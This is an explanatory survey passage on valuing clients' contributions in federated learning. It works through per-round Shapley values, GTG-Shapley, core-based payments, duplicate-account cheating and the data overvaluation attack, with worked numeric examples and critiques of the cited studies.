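Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, so several hospitals can build a diagnostic model without sharing patient records. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes a use in reinsurance, where competing insurers train a model together and need to agree on how to divide the profits. The participants, called clients, are the players in this game. There are often few clients, which should make Shapley values easier to compute, but nobody can pool the data and retrain the model.

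Training proceeds in rounds, coordinated by a server:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's parameters.
3. The server averages the updates, usually with more weight on clients that have more data, and adds the average to the model.

Computing the ordinary Shapley value would require a complete federated training run for every coalition of clients. Ten hospitals form 1,023 coalitions, and each hospital belongs to 512 of them, so each would have to take part in 512 training runs to measure its contribution to a single run. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the limit for exact calculation at about 20 clients, which form more than a million coalitions.

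### Valuing the updates in each round

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by valuing the updates that clients already send during training. After each round, the server takes the model from the start of the round, applies the average update of a subset of that round's clients, and scores the result on validation data. It does this for every subset, then applies the Shapley formula to the scores, with that round's clients as the players. A client that did not take part in a round gets zero for that round. A client's federated Shapley value is the sum of its values over all rounds.

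For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, currently 0, and its validation loss is (w − 10)²/2. Three clients have equally large datasets. A and B would each raise w by 6, and C would raise it by 12. The server can test every combination without contacting them again:

| Updates used | New w | Validation loss | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 8 | 42 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 42 |
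| C | 12 | 2 | 48 |
| A, B | 6 | 8 | 42 |
| A, C | 9 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| B, C | 9 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 2 | 48 |

A reduces the loss by 42 when it comes first, by 0.75 on average when it comes second, and by −1.5 when it comes last. Its value is therefore (42 + 0.75 − 1.5)/3 = 13.75, and B's is the same. C's value is (48 + 7.5 + 6)/3 = 20.5. The three values add up to 48, the improvement in this round.

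A and B have leave-one-out values of −1.5 because removing either one alone would have made the model slightly better. Their Shapley values are still quite high because the server averages the updates instead of adding them. Any single update produces most of the improvement, so the first client in an ordering gets most of the credit, and each client comes first in the same number of orderings.

### Luck in the order of participation

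The federated Shapley value satisfies versions of the usual axioms. The values in each round sum to the change in score during that round, so the values across all rounds sum to the total improvement. Linearity also holds. Symmetry and the null player axiom apply within a round, so two clients get the same value for a round if their updates are interchangeable in that round.

Symmetry does not extend across rounds. The loss after the round above is 2, so if a client with the same data as C joins for the first time in the next round, that round's clients have at most 2 to divide, compared with 48 in the first round.

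Wang and colleagues consider this dependence on order an advantage, because early data can influence the model more than late data. This makes sense as an account of how the model developed, but it is hard to defend as a basis for payment when the server chooses clients at random. In one of their experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 25 rounds. Each client had a 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, chance of never being picked, in which case it would get nothing however good its data were. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) also warns that the federated Shapley value may introduce unfairness.

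The inflated value of early rounds also makes clients with wrong labels harder to find. Wang and colleagues gave 20 of the 100 clients some wrong labels and inspected clients from the lowest value up. When all clients had similar data, federated Shapley and leave-one-out values did about equally well at finding these clients. When each client held images of only a few digits, the Shapley values did better. Rescaling each round's values so that all rounds counted equally made the clients with wrong labels much easier to identify, but the rescaled values no longer sum to the model's total improvement.

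The results for choosing useful clients were less consistent. Wang and colleagues repeated the training while ignoring the lowest-valued clients in each round. On handwritten digits, Shapley values beat both leave-one-out and random choice when the clients had similar data. When the clients' data differed, leave-one-out did better than Shapley values if the server ignored only a small share of clients. Clients that had taken part only a few times were more likely to have negative values, so the ranking partly reflected how often the server had picked them.

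Valuing updates separately can also weaken privacy. An individual update may reveal something about a client's data, so federations can mask the updates so that the server can recover only their average. But the server can't score the subsets from the average alone. The clients would have to give up some of this protection or find a way to score the subsets under encryption.

### GTG-Shapley

With 10 clients, each round has 1,024 subsets to score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, measured where the time went in a method of this kind and found that scoring the rebuilt models took about 98.5 per cent of it. Their method, Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley, therefore tries to score fewer models. It uses permutation sampling within each round, with three changes:

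- If the whole round changes the score by no more than a set threshold, every client gets zero for that round.
- Within an order, scoring stops once the remaining gain is small, as in Ghorbani and Zou's truncated method.
- The clients take turns in the first positions of the sampled orders, because those positions earn most of the credit.

Skipping a round because its total gain is small can miss large contributions that cancel out. If one client's update would raise accuracy by three percentage points and another's would lower it by three, the total gain may be near zero, and both clients receive zero credit for that round.

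Liu and colleagues divided handwritten digits among 10 clients in five ways. With so few clients, they could retrain on every coalition to calculate the ordinary Shapley values for comparison. GTG-Shapley was the fastest method in all five settings. When the clients had similar data, it was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. Its errors stayed below 0.01 on all three measures, except when clients held mostly different digits.

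These results are good evidence that a server can approximate retraining-based values without retraining, at least for a simple task. However, every client took part in every round, so the experiments didn't test the case where the server's choice of clients affects the credit. The largest errors also came in a setting where clients had very different data, which is where a federation would most need the values.

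Like In-Run Data Shapley, these methods give an early update no credit for making later ones more useful. Zeng, Tian and colleagues try to correct this with Ripple Shapley, which adds a data point's immediate effect to a second term that tracks its influence on later rounds of the same training run.

### Choosing clients by value

A server can also use Shapley values during training to decide which clients to pick next. In *Game of Gradients*, Nagalapatti and Narayanam (2021) consider the case where the clients with data relevant to the server's task aren't known in advance. Their algorithm, S-FedAvg, calculates Shapley values from the clients' updates and uses these values to select relevant clients with high probability. They report better results than alternative methods on image classification and speech recognition.

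In *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023), the server first goes through all the clients in a random order, a few per round. After that, it always picks the clients with the highest average GTG-Shapley values, then updates those clients' averages.

The first pass favors clients picked early, though. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, the pass takes 10 rounds, and the clients in the first round divide a much larger improvement than those in the tenth. The early clients therefore start with high averages, however good or bad their data is. Their averages will fall as later rounds bring smaller gains, so other clients may get another chance, but by then the model has learned mainly from the early group.

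Choosing the highest-valued clients also ignores overlap between their data, just as it does with training points.

### Parties with different features of the same people

The cases so far are examples of horizontal federated learning, in which clients have the same kind of record for different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people, so the players are sets of features. For example, a bank might have data on its customers' incomes and a retailer might have data on what they buy, and together they could predict who will repay a loan.

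*Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) values the parties without training a model. Its method, Shapley-CMI, uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much a party's features reveal about the label beyond what other parties' features reveal. Averaging this quantity over all orders in which the parties could join gives the party's Shapley value.

Suppose, for example, that the bank and the retailer each hold one random bit about every customer, and the label is "yes" exactly when the two bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. The party that joins second therefore adds one bit of information, so each party's Shapley value is 1/2.

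This approach gives the parties a value before they agree on a model, and the value doesn't depend on which model they choose. The drawback is that it measures the information in the data, not how much of it a real model can extract. To check the results, the paper combined feature importance scores from several accurate models and compared them with the Shapley-CMI values, finding correlations mostly above 0.8. Correlations with individual models varied considerably, so the choice of model would matter if the parties used model-based values to set payments.

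### Payments chosen from the core

*Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a payment rule based on the core. Clients submit only their locally trained models, without bids or valuations of their data, and the server averages and scores these models to calculate the payments.

Ji and colleagues assume that clients benefit from using the shared model as well as from being paid. A client's gain is the accuracy of the shared model minus that of its local model, multiplied by what accuracy is worth to that client. The utility of a coalition is the sum of its members' gains from the model they train together, plus the server's budget. The server is also a player, and a coalition without it has no utility.

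Suppose hospital A's own model is 70 per cent accurate, hospital B's is 80 per cent, and their shared model is 90 per cent. If each percentage point is worth one unit of money, A gains 20 and B gains 10. The server has a budget of 10.

The calculation starts from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard rule in auction theory that gives each client what its participation adds to the others' gains. A would receive 10, because B gains 10 with A and nothing without it. B would receive 20. Each hospital's total benefit would then be 30, which is its leave-one-out value in this game. But the payments total 30, and the server has only 10.

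Ji and colleagues therefore choose the division in the core that is closest to the VCG totals. In the example, the two hospitals' gains and the budget add up to 40, and the closest division gives each hospital a total benefit of 20. A gains 20 from the model, so it receives no payment, and the whole budget of 10 goes to B, which gains only 10 from the model.

Redundant data usually leave the core empty, but with a server involved, the core is non-empty whenever the full set of clients produces the best model, because giving the entire surplus to the server satisfies every constraint. If a smaller group produces a better model because of noise or overfitting, Ji and colleagues relax the constraints by an amount ε, much as the least core does.

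This guarantee mostly protects the server. No group of clients receives more than it adds plus ε, so the server and the remaining clients have no reason to drop them. It does not ensure that the hospitals get what they could achieve by training together without this server, because the game assigns zero value to any group without the server. Hospitals that could set up their own server would have to negotiate from a different utility function.

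The payment rule also limits how much a client can gain by training on false data to the client's VCG payment minus its actual payment, plus ε. This limit is 10 for each hospital in the example, which equals the entire budget, so the guarantee can be weak when the budget is small. The guarantee also assumes that false data lower the shared model's expected accuracy. The rule minimises the squares of these limits to keep them small, although the printed formula has the opposite sign on ε, which looks like a mistake.

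For larger federations, the server samples coalitions as Yan and Procaccia do. It does not need to train any more models, because it can average the local models it already has.

The experiments were small. In one, five clients shared a set of handwritten digits, and one client corrupted its data. Its benefit generally fell as it added more noise, removed more data or mislabeled more images, but rose slightly at 10 per cent noise. Ji and colleagues explain that a little noise can reduce overfitting. Another experiment divided the iris dataset, which has only 150 flowers, among 10 clients, so each had about 13. The tests show that carelessly prepared or damaged data tend to lower a client's reward, but in none of them did a client look for the most profitable way to cheat.

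### Entering twice

A client can cheat to get more credit by registering more than once. Suppose two clients have identical data, and a model trained on one or more copies of it has a utility of 1. The Shapley value gives each client 1/2. If one client opens a second account with the same data, the three accounts are interchangeable and get 1/3 each, so that client gets 2/3 in total. With nine accounts, it would get 9/10.

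The least core gives the same result. With two players, each is worth 1 alone, so e* is 1/2 and both get 1/2. With three players, e* rises to 2/3 and each gets 1/3. Any other method that satisfies symmetry and efficiency also gives these answers, because interchangeable players must split the total of 1 equally.

Giving up efficiency helps only partly. The leave-one-out value of an exact copy is zero, whether or not the clients are honest. Under the Banzhaf value, the cheating client's total stays at 1/2, while the honest client's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the server divides a fixed sum in proportion to these values, the cheating client again gets 2/3 of it.

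The simplest solution is to verify who the clients are and count each organisation as one player. This is realistic for a group of hospitals but much harder for an app with anonymous users. The server could also look for identical updates, although a client could avoid detection by adding a little noise to its second copy.

Data sources can raise their rewards by submitting duplicated or noisy data. To discourage this, *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism that combines a semivalue, such as the Shapley value, with a utility function that uses validation data unknown to the sources. The paper proves that the mechanism is fair for Bayesian models, which explicitly represent uncertainty about their parameters. It also proves that honesty is an equilibrium for these models, meaning that no source benefits from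 lying if the others are honest.

Clients may also lie about how much sharing their data would cost them. *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, a 2025 paper about data markets, shows that when only the owners know these costs, leave-one-out and Data Shapley payments don't give them a reason to report the costs truthfully. It proposes auction-style payments instead.

### Misreporting during valuation

Retraining the model on different coalitions to value the data creates a subtler problem. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* that the clients do this retraining themselves, on data the server can't see. A client can train the final model honestly and then misreport during the valuation.

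A server can compute Shapley values for blocks of data, such as records from different departments, and then add up the values of each client's blocks. Suppose hospital 1 has blocks a and b, and hospital 2 has block c. Hospital 1's total is v(N), the utility of the model trained on all three blocks, minus the Shapley value of c. The better the model trained on a and c performs, the more credit c gets and the less is left for hospital 1. That model's utility enters hospital 1's total with a weight of −1/6, so hospital 1 benefits if the model performs badly. Hospital 1 can influence the result because it trains part of the model.

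By misreporting in this way, an attacker could increase its Shapley value by 77 per cent and its leave-one-out value by 97 per cent, on average over the federated learning tasks that Zheng and colleagues tested. The final model was unchanged, so its accuracy would not reveal the attack. Other linear methods, including Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value, are also vulnerable. Hiding which coalition is being tested doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can estimate which behaviour will help on average.

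Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, first treats each client's entire dataset as one player and calculates ordinary Shapley values for the clients. It then divides each client's value among that client's blocks. In the example, the total for hospital 1 depends only on the models trained on a and b together, c alone, and all three blocks. The model trained on a and c no longer affects it. In every coalition that hospital 1 joins, a better model raises its value, so it has no reason to sabotage any of them.

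Honesty is then a client's best strategy, provided mainly that the client believes its full dataset is the best it can contribute to any coalition. Zheng and colleagues argue that a client who knew of something better would already have used it to train the final model. This seems reasonable for a client that understands its data well, but less so for one that discovers during the valuation that leaving out some mislabeled records improves its score. The guarantee also applies to the client's expected value, given its beliefs about what the others will report.

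Truth-Shapley doesn't prevent a client from entering twice. Two accounts count as two players in the first stage, so a client with two copies of the same data still gets 2/3.

The per-round methods avoid this attack because they don't ask clients to retrain. The same update determines both the client's value and its effect on the shared model, so a client can't send a good update for training and a bad one for valuation.

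### Rewards that change with the averaging rule

Even if every client is honest, the rewards can depend on how the server combines the updates. Common rules take a plain average, carry over momentum from earlier rounds, or adapt the step size for each parameter. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) found that Shapley values led to unstable reward allocations across these rules. A client could therefore argue for the rule that gives it the largest reward, even if another would produce a better model.

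*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, February 2026) proposed averaging over the rules. The method trains the model many times, and in each round of each run, the server picks one of five rules at random. A client's reward is its average share of the credit over all the runs.

They compared 30 such runs with single runs of eight fixed rules, in 324 combinations of datasets and settings. The standard deviation of the rewards between the randomised runs was at most a quarter of that between the fixed rules. This isn't very surprising, since runs that mix the same five rules should resemble each other more than runs that each use a different rule.

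Rewards can vary little and still be wrong, so the study also measured how far the averages were from a "ground truth". The abstract reports that FedRandom reduced this distance by more than a third in half of the scenarios. The detailed results are much weaker. Across 36 settings, each averaged over nine repetitions, the reduction exceeds a third in only three, and the median reduction is about 11 per cent.

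The ground truth is also questionable, because it is just each client's share of the total number of examples. If that were the right measure of contribution, the server could count the examples and wouldn't need Shapley values.

Thirty runs also take 30 times the computation and communication of one. Geimer and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable for a small group of organisations with powerful hardware, which are the most likely to share rewards. However, if the server sets rewards using separate runs, clients may again have a reason to behave differently in those runs than in the one that produces the final model.

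### Use in working federations

Recent research doesn't establish whether any working federation pays its clients by Shapley or core values, or weights their updates by them. Geimer and colleagues' federations, more than 12,000 in total, were all simulated, and Zheng and colleagues demonstrated their attack in experiments rather than in a federation that pays its members. In November 2026, *Rewarding the Heroes* still described sampling-based methods such as TMC-Shapley as impractical in the time available for a training round.

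Ordinary federated averaging weights clients by the number of examples they report, which is easy to compute but also easy to exaggerate. A small consortium with a trusted validation set could test per-round Shapley values alongside these weights with little extra computation. With five hospitals, there are only 32 combinations of updates to score in each round. The members also know each other well enough to notice if one of them signs up twice.
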